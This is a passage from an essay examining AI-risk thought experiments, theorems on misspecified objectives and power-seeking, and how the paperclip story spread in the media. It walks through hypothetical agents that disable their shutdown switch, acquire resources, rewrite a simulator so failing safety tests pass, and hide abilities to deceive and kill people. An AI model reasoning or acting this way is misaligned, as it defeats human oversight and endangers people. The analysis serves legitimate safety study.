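| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

For the first three steps, the machine makes Midas much better off. If he checked on it then, he would probably conclude that he had given it the right objective. At eight units of gold he is only as well off as when he started, and after that he is worse off.

The bad result depends on several conditions. If gold and food came out of separate budgets, the machine would have no reason to touch the food. If welfare were gold plus food, every split would give ten, and leaving food out of the machine's goal would do no harm. The machine also has to keep going, since a weaker one that stopped at five would have helped. The paperclip maximizer meets these conditions in an extreme form, because it can use every atom and never has enough paperclips.

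### What the theorems prove

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in a paper at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In their model, people want more of each of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs among them, and each feature has a lowest possible level. A robot's objective counts only some of these features. The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's efforts settle at a final state, every feature left out of the objective will be at its lowest level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

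This alone doesn't show that people end up worse off, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Their second theorem gives conditions under which people do. For any level of welfare, however low, the possible states of the world that are at least that good must form a limited region, so that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. If some omitted feature can also fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete objective will eventually push welfare down to that level or below it. Because this holds for any level, the possible loss has no limit. In the example of gold and food, the loss does have a limit, because Midas can't have less than no food.

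They illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the objective. Total welfare rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens whichever two features the designers choose. The NeurIPS reviewers (2020) were mostly favorable but questioned how well the results applied to real systems.

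In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, Neth objects that the second theorem is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It predicts a loss only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, which often isn't possible. In one of his examples, a person who starts out badly off gains overall even though the machine reduces an omitted feature to nothing. The theorem also excludes any measure of welfare that limits how bad things can get, although an incomplete objective can clearly do harm in those cases too.

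Neth replaces its condition with a simpler one: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this holds, the first theorem implies that a machine that completes its optimization will leave people worse off than they are today. Midas meets this condition as long as he starts with some gold and some food. The result covers only the final outcome, not how long it takes to get there.

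One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective omits, so that every gain it records is real. This is hard because nobody has a full list of what to protect. Another is to let people revise the objective as they go, so that it always includes whatever matters most at the moment. They proved that this can work if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. Wiener had asked for much the same in 1960, when he worried about machines too fast for their owners. Neth points out, though, that these revisions require people to measure the things they left out of the objective, often because they couldn't measure them.

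*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much people would have to tell a machine to make it safe. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, regardless of how the AI brings them about. An outcome is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is what people would get from an AI that acts without any knowledge of the world or of their wishes. Such an AI is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The lower baseline is what people would get from a highly capable AI pursuing a goal unrelated to their wishes.

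The main theorem sets a minimum on the information about people's wishes that the objective must contain if the AI is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(t, a)

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. The threshold is *t*, and *a* is roughly the score from pursuing an unrelated goal. *D* measures the gap between *t* and *a*, and equals *t* log₂(*t*/*a*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *a*)). The minimum is therefore high when safe outcomes are rare and when the AI can't reliably reach any given one. In the second case, the objective has to cover a great many alternatives.

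Marklund and colleagues think the requirement would be prohibitive in practice. They suggest that specifying a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent would need millions or billions of such outcomes to fall back on. But the formula can give much smaller numbers. If *t* is 0.5, *a* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion, *D* is about 4 and the minimum is about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is far less data than developers already use for training. Their conclusion depends on safe outcomes being far rarer than one in a thousand. That may well be true of a superintelligence that can rearrange the world, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

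The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no clue about how good any other is. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. A second version of the theorem allows for groups of equally good outcomes, but knowing how good one group is still gives no clue about another. The argument that grouping would hardly reduce the requirement applies only when the AI's actions have fully predictable results and all the outcomes in a group are equally easy to reach.

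In this model, as in the example of gold and food, the danger comes from competence. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid, with an objective that counts outages and passed safety tests. A clumsy agent would cause a few minor problems. A very capable one might reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid could eventually suffer a catastrophic blackout as a result. The designers could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but they could not anticipate every trick the agent might find.

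Marklund and colleagues prove that even an objective containing very little information can leave people better off than the harmless baseline, if designers choose it well and limit the AI's power by keeping it close enough to its default behavior. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and it holds as long as some of the best default behaviors turn out better than others. As in the earlier paper, the catastrophe result assumes that nobody changes the objective after the AI has started to learn about its surroundings. It also assumes that the AI maximizes its objective. Developers usually train a system for a limited time and then release it with its settings fixed, and the paper leaves open whether such a system would behave like a maximizer.

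## What argument remains when the stories are taken away?

The theorems about Midas begin with a machine that already maximizes the wrong thing. A full argument for danger also has to explain why anyone would build such a machine, and why nobody could stop it. Without any paperclips, gold or brooms, it goes roughly like this:

1. People may build AI agents that are much better than people at planning and acting in the world.
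2. Some of these agents may have goals that differ from what people want, and their makers may not find out in time.
3. Most such goals give an agent reason to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
4. An agent that acts on these reasons could succeed even if people resisted.

If all four premises are true, people could permanently lose control of their future, and perhaps their lives. No step in the argument involves malice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes the disasters it describes to AIs pursuing their goals.

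The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a well-known version in 2021, covering the period up to 2070. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets it out in six premises. Carlsmith's version adds the premises that people will have strong incentives to build such agents and that losing control to them would be a catastrophe. Some philosophers dispute even the second of these, because they think humanity's replacements might be wiser than humans.

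### Capable agents

In this argument, an agent is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a very capable AI need not be an agent, but he expects people to build agents because a system that can carry out a long plan by itself can replace a worker. A language model becomes an agent of sorts when the software around it lets it make a plan, act on it and adjust to the results.

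None of the stories gives a reason to believe premise 1. The paperclip maximizer and Minsky's machine simply start out with enormous abilities. The Midas story obscures the premise, because the golden touch is not an agent. It makes no plans and does nothing until Midas touches something, so a listener could easily picture AI as a dangerous tool. The apprentice's story comes closest to illustrating the premise, or at least to showing why people would want an agent, since the apprentice would rather not carry the water himself.

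### Goals that differ from ours

Premise 2 rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence puts almost no limit on final goals. A machine whose goal is to compute the digits of pi could become more intelligent without concluding that art or human happiness was more worthwhile. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects this to the philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1738 that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding the means to an end, and improving that skill does not determine which end to pursue.

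The thesis is only about what is possible, and it allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as easily as one devoted to digits of pi. Premise 2 therefore needs some further reason to expect mistakes. Thorstad lists the usual reasons: developers may misspecify the goal, the agent may learn the wrong one, and either fault may be hard to detect, especially if the agent has reason to hide it. In one experiment, an agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

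Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but he thinks the argument needs misalignment that is far more severe. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. A dangerous agent would have to give much too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that getting enough of it would outweigh the loss. He finds no example of a wrongly learned goal that comes close to this, and many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

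Thorstad also tested a scenario from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumors so that it can test drugs on them. He asked GPT-4o, by then an outdated model, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and curing cancer were its only aim. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the claim that an AI must take orders literally. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would act after long training to get results, because the model only had to describe what it would do and gained nothing by choosing the harmful plan.

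Tarsney's weaker version of the premise is that developers cannot be extremely confident, before they release a new agent, that they have removed its dangerous tendencies. He is unsure how hard alignment will be.

The paperclip maximizer illustrates the orthogonality thesis very well, but doesn't show the mistake that gave the machine its goal. The Midas story shows a mistake in choosing an objective but obscures orthogonality, because the foolish goal belongs to Midas and the wiser being, Bacchus, disapproves of it. The broom in the apprentice's story has no intelligence, so a listener may well conclude that a cleverer broom would have stopped when the tub was full. If the orthogonality thesis is right, nobody can assume that.

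### Why unrelated goals can lead to the same means

In 2012 Bostrom defined a convergent means as something that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. The usual examples are survival, resources, self-improvement, and keeping one's present goals. An agent has reason to keep its goals because it will probably do less to achieve them if they change.

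Suppose one agent transcribes old newspapers and another tests whether large numbers are prime. Each has ten computers and 100 days. In a day, a computer can transcribe 50 pages or test three numbers. Each agent can start work now, or spend the first 20 days acquiring ten more computers.

| Choice | Computer-days of work | Pages transcribed | Numbers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now (10 computers for 100 days) | 1,000 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
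| Acquire first (20 computers for 80 days) | 1,600 | 80,000 | 4,800 |

Both agents do 60 percent better by acquiring computers first, although neither cares about computers for their own sake. The goal doesn't affect the choice, because a computer-day produces the same number of pages, or of tests, under either option.

A maximizer would not stop at 20 computers either. If it has 100 days and can double its stock every 20 days, doubling three times gives it 80 computers with 40 days left, or 3,200 computer-days. A fourth doubling gives the same total, and a fifth would leave no time for work. With 200 days, the best plan is to double eight or nine times, which means at least 2,560 computers.

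The same argument applies to avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent has 100 days to work, but its owner plans to switch it off after 50. An agent that starts work at once will lose half its output, while one that first spends a day disabling the switch will lose only one percent.

These conclusions depend on how long it takes to acquire computers and how risky it is. If acquiring ten computers took 60 days, 20 computers would have only 40 days to work, or 800 computer-days, so both agents would start work immediately instead. An attempt to acquire computers might also alert the owner, who would then shut the agent down before it had done any work. If the chance of this is 5 percent, the newspaper agent would still print an average of 0.95 × 80,000 = 76,000 pages, so it goes ahead. It would accept any risk below 37.5 percent.

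Now suppose the newspaper agent's goal is only to finish 40,000 pages within the 100 days, with no credit for extra pages or for finishing early. Ten computers can do this in 80 days. The agent has nothing to gain from more computers, so even a tiny drawback would be reason enough not to get them.

Breakdowns complicate this. Suppose the agent has a 98 percent chance of finishing on time with ten computers and a 99.5 percent chance with 20. If acquiring the extra ten has no downside, it will acquire them. But if acquiring them carries a 5 percent risk of shutdown, its chance of success falls to about 94.5 percent, and it does better to start work with the ten it has. The limit on its goal has reduced the largest risk it will accept from 37.5 percent to about 1.5 percent.

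Limiting an AI's goal therefore helps a great deal if the AI must give up something it values to acquire more resources, and may not help at all if it doesn't. For example, Bostrom's AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips can take another planet to help count them without giving up anything it values.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an action's value as a means depends on its drawbacks, the constraints and the alternatives. A comparison like the one in the table shows only that one option beats another, not that it is the best available. Observing that successful agents tend to own many computers would not be enough either, because something else might explain both the computers and the success. Other agents' reactions also matter. If the owner lends extra computers only to agents he can switch off, the newspaper agent may do best by leaving the switch alone.

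Minsky's machine, whose only goal is a proof, illustrates premise 3 most clearly. The paperclip maximizer illustrates it less clearly, because paperclips are made of matter and a listener may suppose that a goal with no physical product would be safe. The Midas story does not illustrate it at all, because the golden touch does nothing to protect itself and is washed away in a river.

Even without convergence, an agent could try to preserve itself because someone deliberately gave it that goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions two groups who might do this: people who would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and well-meaning people who just want a more humanlike companion.

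### Could such an agent win?

The paperclip story assumes premise 4. People hardly appear in it, and there is no account of how the machine beat their armies or got past their engineers. The apprentice's story shows a failed attempt to resist, since the axe only doubles the number of brooms, but then a sorcerer stronger than the brooms appears. Midas's gift never resists him, so the premise doesn't come up in his story.

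Much of the argument depends on whether one system gets far ahead of the others. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel is concerned that the classic scenarios often involve a massive jump in a single system's abilities. If many systems have similar abilities, one that tries to seize power has to overcome the others as well as people, unless the other systems join it.

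Tarsney explains several ways an agent's success in gaining power could be disastrous. Humans losing power might be a catastrophe in itself. The agent might use its power for a final goal that leaves no room for people. Or it might kill or enslave them on the way to that goal, so that they could not threaten it later.

An agent could also want some power without wanting it enough to destroy anyone. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a critic who made this point using nation-states as an example. They reply that nation-states do carry a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe, at least over the relevant period. The comparison seems to support both sides. States have competed for power for centuries without wiping out humanity, but nuclear weapons have since made them able to do enormous harm without wanting to.

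### The dispute over power

Philosophers disagree mainly about premise 3. Thorstad thinks Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims, that power would help with many goals and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

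*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if staying in operation serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve the whole set. Heylighen objects that the usual scenarios give the agent one overriding goal, whereas people constantly trade off their goals. For example, people who want to lose weight eat without restraint when they are hungry and remember that goal when they are less hungry.

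But having several goals does not by itself make an agent safe. An agent that wanted both newspaper pages and prime numbers would still acquire computers first. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because some of his goals count against it. The objection works only if AI agents also have such goals and give them enough weight.

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which relies on a kind of counting. In a much simpler version, a robot must end up in one of four places, one of which is "off." If we assign four different scores to the places in every possible order, "off" scores highest in only a quarter of the orders. Most ways of scoring the places therefore favor staying on. The actual theorem covers places the robot can move between, and shows that positions with more options tend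 to do better when the scores are shuffled.

A robot that tries to stay on will not necessarily try to take over the world, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad also argues that the same counting could be used to predict that robots will choose to be harmless. He imagines replacing "off" with Dreamland, a network of 97 rooms that the robot can never leave and where it can only count sheep. Now 97 of the 100 places are in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning most robots will want to go there. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make robots harmless. If a sophisticated robot would instead see that counting sheep is hardly different from being off, then the number of places does not predict what it will do.

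Thorstad's other objection is that nobody shuffles an agent's values. He would score helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the scores were swapped, he would rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more orderings that would make him a criminal. But those extra orderings don't make it any more likely that he could have become one. Similarly, he thinks imperfect training could reliably teach a superintelligence that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

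He had already made much of this argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Tarsney wrote partly in response. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about agents' rewards and surroundings. His own model assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He draws the agent's goals at random, in a way that favors no outcome in advance, to represent complete ignorance of what they are. He defines an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about, including gambles.

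Tarsney proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's options in every direction, as money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent could get much the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

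J. Dmitri Gallow warned that results showing power is useful can come too easily, because power is obviously useful if it means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. His *Instrumental Divergence* models agents with random desires and finds only biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires, and having more choices later. Tarsney replies that even simple results are informative if they show that an agent would make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

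He concedes that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

| Agent | Expected score in A | Expected score in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes score 1, one scores 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
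| Hard to please (one outcome scores 1, three score 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the worst outcome, while the other agent wants the power to bring about the best. If we ranked either position as more powerful and predicted that both agents would choose it, we would be wrong about one of them. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which ones random agents will tend to choose.

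The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every maximizer would be tempted to seek such power, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. But in a world where many strong agents keep one another in check, convergence may be of little help in predicting what any of them will do. An agent can also have power without making others worse off. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza, which harms none of the others.

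Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. For the newspaper agent, acquiring computers at a 5 percent risk of shutdown raises the expected number of pages from 50,000 to 76,000 but lowers the chance of reaching 50,000 from certainty to 95 percent. Whether acquiring them promotes the goal depends on whether promotion means raising the expected number of pages or the chance of reaching 50,000.

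Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. Thorstad doesn't deny that power is useful. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws, and allows that developers might produce agents that are averse to power or whose values are good enough to make their power harmless. They therefore disagree largely about premise 2, and how reliably training gives agents goals that count against taking power. The paperclip story doesn't help with this question, because its machine has only one goal and nothing that might restrain it.

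They also disagree about who has to prove what. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs an equally strong argument, particularly when governments are already acting on it. Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Both can be right, since an unproven danger may still be likely enough to justify precautions. But dismissing the danger requires showing that power-seeking is very unlikely, and Thorstad's objections do not show that.

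### What a thought experiment can prove

The paperclip maximizer is a counterexample to the claim that no very intelligent machine could have a worthless goal, provided that its description contains no hidden contradiction. It does not show how often such machines would arise, because it is only one case and the probability depends on the other possible cases too.

If each of the four premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent (0.9⁴). If each has a 50 percent chance, the result is about 6 percent. The same story is equally consistent with either figure. Garfinkel has a related worry that the classic arguments often rely on vague concepts and toy thought experiments, which he doubts amount to strong evidence.

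Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, defended thought experiments in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, a blog post of January 2022. He used "anchor" for a class of things that resemble future AI well enough to help people predict it. Current systems are the obvious anchor, but new abilities often appear as systems grow, so people who extend present trends can miss important changes. Humans are another, though people are too quick to see human traits in machines. The paperclip maximizer comes from asking what a perfect optimizer would do. Steinhardt valued that question because its answers often contradict predictions based on the other two anchors, and so may include things those predictions leave out.

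He also acknowledged that treating AI as a perfect optimizer ignores most of what researchers know about neural networks, including that they often generalize in natural ways and that people can examine their internal workings. He thought this made researchers who relied on this anchor too pessimistic. In his view, thought experiments could point to a problem but were seldom accurate enough in their details to solve it.

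In a follow-up post, *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, and thought experiments 2. He would have accepted weighting thought experiments twice as heavily as current systems, but not a five-to-one ratio in either direction. One reader objected that future AI would resemble humans in some respects and not in others, so a single weight for each anchor meant little. Steinhardt answered that the numbers were a quick way to expose hidden disagreements.

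As a rule of thumb, if he could not strongly rule out a hypothesis from one of his three main anchors after an hour's thought, he also gave it at least a 30 percent chance of eventually gaining support from the other two. This is one way to turn a possibility into a probability, but the figure comes from his judgment, not from the thought experiment. Someone who trusts thought experiments less could reasonably choose a much lower figure.

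In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), the writer Erik J. Larson argues that the paperclip maximizer and similar thought experiments reveal more about people's intuitions and fears than about AI. He contrasts it with famous earlier thought experiments. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, in which a visitor would find parts pushing other parts and nothing that explained a perception. Einstein, at 16, wondered what he would see if he ran alongside a beam of light. Newton watched an apple fall and asked whether the same force was pulling on the Moon.

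Newton could check his idea, but Leibniz's mill allows no such check, and this difference bears on Larson's claim. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's center as the apple is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be about 3,600 times smaller than the apple's, and it is. Leibniz's mill tends to convince only people who already doubt that matter can think.

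The paperclip maximizer, taken alone, is more like the mill. Nobody can observe a superintelligence, so listeners can judge only by intuition whether the machine's behavior is plausible, and Larson has a good point there. But premises 2 and 3 also cover less powerful agents, which researchers can test. They can give agents unrelated tasks and see whether they gather resources without being told to, whether they resist shutdown, and whether they stop when doing these things takes more effort.

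## How did the stories spread, and how did their meaning change?

Before 2014, few people had heard of the paperclip maximizer apart from some philosophers, programmers and regulars on sites like LessWrong. In September 2026, the Associated Press mentioned it in the first sentence of a news story, alongside nuclear war and engineered disease, and explained it only later. In between, writers changed who gave the machine its goal, and some came to read the story as being about companies.

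### A book and a blog post

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Chen's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (2014) explained the book's best-known example, the paperclip maximizer, to readers who had probably never seen it. In her version, the machine first collects paperclips, then makes itself smarter to get more, and ends up buying them, stealing them and perhaps turning the Earth into a factory. She kept Bostrom's point that the danger need not come from evil motives. But she summed up the plot as "'Harmless' goal, bad programming, end of the human race," which suggests that good programming would have prevented the disaster.

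The story reached a much larger audience in January 2015, when the blogger Tim Urban told a variant of it on his site, Wait But Why, in *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), two long posts explaining superintelligence. The first post had been shared 22,000 times on social media by the time the second appeared, according to a forum post by Ryan, also titled *The AI Revolution*, which predicted that the series would become the standard popular introduction. Muehlhauser (2015), who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, wrote *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* to correct some of the details, but thought the series was probably already among the most-read introductions of the past decade.

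Urban used marketing notes instead of paperclips. In his story, Robotica, a startup with 15 employees, is developing a robot arm named Turry that writes "We love our customers" on small cards. Turry photographs each note, compares it with samples of human handwriting, and uses a good or bad rating to improve. Its programmed goal is to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as it can, and to keep getting better at it.

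One day Turry asks for examples of casual English. Company rules forbid connecting a self-teaching AI to the internet, but the engineers know that their competitors are working hard, so they connect it for an hour. A month later everyone in the office starts coughing and dies, along with everyone else on Earth. Within a year, mile-high stacks of notes cover the planet, and Turry then builds probes to write more notes elsewhere.

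This version fills two gaps in Bostrom's. It describes how the machine wins. Turry hides its abilities, tricks people into helping it make tiny robots, and has the robots release poison gas. The story also puts the makers in a race, which gives them a believable reason to be careless. It shows a little more of the victims too, though the machine is the only character with a name.

Urban's account of the machine's motives is weaker. He tells a story about a misspecified goal, writing that an AI's motivation is whatever its makers programmed and that Turry keeps the same goal throughout. But the good and bad ratings in his story are a simple form of training, and Turry might have learned the wrong goal from them. It might have come to want good ratings, which it could get more easily by tampering with the camera than by writing neatly.

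He followed it with a list of wishes that go wrong. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces, one that has to keep them safe locks them in their homes, and one that has to end hunger kills everybody. After reading these, people could easily remember Turry's story as another badly worded wish.

Muehlhauser objected to Urban's statement that Turry started out friendly and later became unfriendly. He wrote that, in the usual sense of the terms, such an AI was unfriendly all along but had been too weak to do harm. Urban says nearly the same thing later in his post. Muehlhauser also doubted that developers could build a capable system first and revise its goal afterward. He compared this to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. The expert would have to abandon Windows and start from a system that others had spent decades designing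 for security.

### Playing the machine

Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, had read *Superintelligence* and spent time on LessWrong. He wanted to learn the programming language JavaScript, and thought a game about a paperclip maximizer would take a weekend, but it took nine months. He released *Universal Paperclips* on October 9, 2017, and Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, most of them to the end. The number of players eventually reached two million, according to *2017*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games.

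The player is the AI and starts with only a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, sets their price, and buys wire, marketing and machines that make clips automatically. To get more computing power, the player has to win people's trust by doing them favors. World peace earns 12 points of trust and a cure for male baldness earns 20. Once people trust the AI enough, it releases "hypnodrones" and from then on treats humanity as matter to turn into clips. The game ends when the player has used up the universe and made about 30 septendecillion paperclips (a 3 followed by 55 zeros).

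Lantz thought that playing the game gave people direct experience of the orthogonality thesis, because intelligent players with no use for paperclips became completely absorbed in making them. For someone who can't imagine a clever mind with a stupid goal, this is more persuasive than an argument. But it shows less about how long such a goal would last, since people finish the game and go back to other things they care about, and Bostrom's machine has no other goals.

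Yudkowsky, who spent some hours playing an early version, praised the game because its AI is strategic and doesn't release the drones before it is ready. He also told Wired that the makers of a paperclip maximizer "lose control of what goal it is carrying out" as it improves. He gave this version of the lesson five years before he complained on Twitter about the popular one.

The game illustrates that lesson through its probes, not its main AI, whose goal is paperclips from the first click. Late in the game, the player designs probes that copy themselves and spread through space. More independent probes are more efficient, but some of them undergo "value drift" and turn against the mission, which gives the paperclip maximizer a misalignment problem of its own. The player then has to fight billions of them.

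### A machine that does as it is told

In most later retellings for the general public, the machine is more obedient. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, the historian Yuval Noah Harari tells the factory version and likens the computer to Goethe's broom, because both carry out their orders exactly. His real-life parallel is social media, where companies set their algorithms the goal of increasing user engagement, and the algorithms came to promote outrage because it was effective at doing so.

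Harari also opens the book with the sorcerer's apprentice, but he has doubts about the story's moral. The trouble in the story comes from one person's overconfidence, although people usually acquire dangerous powers by cooperating in large numbers. The story also encourages people to wait for a sorcerer to rescue them, whereas Harari puts his hopes in institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes.

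Journalists wrote about the paperclip maximizer again in September 2026, after several AI executives endorsed slowing development for safety reasons. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips* (2026) said in its subtitle that an AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy us all, since some "might just want to make office equipment." Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) reported warnings from people in the industry that AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

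The Associated Press list of doomsday scenarios, by Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan, came out on September 23 and ran on many sites, including ABC News, as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) brought it to people who handle insurance claims. The article mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. The paperclip story gave reporters a short, ready-made scenario.

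Ortutay and Chan define misalignment as AI models acting without human authorization, coordinating with other models or evading oversight. Their example is an advanced AI that "was told to produce as many paper clips as possible." This AI obeys its instructions too well, although the definition describes disobedience, so readers could reasonably wonder which problem worries researchers.

The passage ends with Bostrom's remark, from his 2003 paper, that we need to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. In the paper, between the paperclip example and this remark, Bostrom warns of a different danger, a "false utopia" that people might now think desirable but that has lost something essential to human flourishing. The remark applies most naturally to this danger, because people might well wish for such a world.

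Business Insider's article on Lantz's game, *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, had replaced the sentence in between with an ellipsis, which made the remark seem to be about paperclips. Ortutay and Chan kept the false utopia but presented it as the point of the paperclip example, even though a world of paperclip factories doesn't sound desirable in the first place. The journalists did not invent the connection, however, because Bostrom mentioned the paperclips and the wish in the same paragraph.

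Scholars merge the stories too. Heylighen begins with Midas, moves on to genies, and then applies the same theme to AI with the paperclip maximizer. People would end up as paperclips, he writes, "just like Midas's loved ones were turned into gold." The comparison makes the paperclip story easier to remember, but it also implies that someone wished for paperclips, as Midas wished for gold. In Bostrom's first version, nobody had asked for them. How-To Geek's *A clicker game about paperclips changed how I think about gaming* likens the player of Lantz's game to the apprentice's broomsticks, "drowning the castle in water made of steel."

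### The company as the maximizer

For much of *Universal Paperclips*, the player is running a business. The AI raises prices, writes catchy jingles, plays the stock market and crushes its competitors, all before it harms anyone. Reviewers noticed the parallel with capitalism. One called it hard to escape, and described financial markets as an intelligence beyond anyone's control that was already taking over the planet for profit. Rhizome's November 2017 essay *Bostrom's Basilisk* found the game's single all-powerful AI remote compared with the politics of the day, but allowed that an AI developed by a ruthless monopolist might destroy the world for narrow ends.

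The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known version of this argument that December. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries and which covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would never consider whether this was a good idea. Then he realized that corporations already behave this way when they pursue growth and market share and ignore everything else.

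Chiang thought this explained why the story appealed to technology executives. He argued that they could imagine the end of the world more easily than the end of capitalism. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his conclusion that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image." His remedy was for companies to recognize the consequences of what they do. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes a later interview in which he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

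The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied a few weeks later in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Fusion power plants resemble stars, he wrote, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that people will never build any. He is right that the resemblance between corporations and AI doesn't show that the AI danger is imaginary. If anything, it makes the danger more plausible, since a corporation that pursues one quantity at everyone's expense is evidence that capable agents can have such narrow goals. The story also isn't false just because executives have their own reasons for finding it appealing.

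Chiang's comparison works better as a claim about corporations, but even there it has limits. Unlike Bostrom's machine, a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a reporter, and it can be restrained by a government, which can fine it or break it up.

Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, reinterpreted the story in an essay titled "Is AI the Paperclip?" Nielsen (2026) quotes its central passage in a February blog post with the same title. Carr thinks the story works better as a fable than as a thought experiment: "It's not really about AIs making paperclips. It's about people making AIs." In his reading, people are the maximizers, and they are using up the world's resources to make AI, which they can't stop making. Chiang had compared companies to the paperclip maximizer, whereas Carr compares AI to the paperclips. The harm in Carr's version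 therefore comes from building AI at all, even if every system works exactly as its makers intend.

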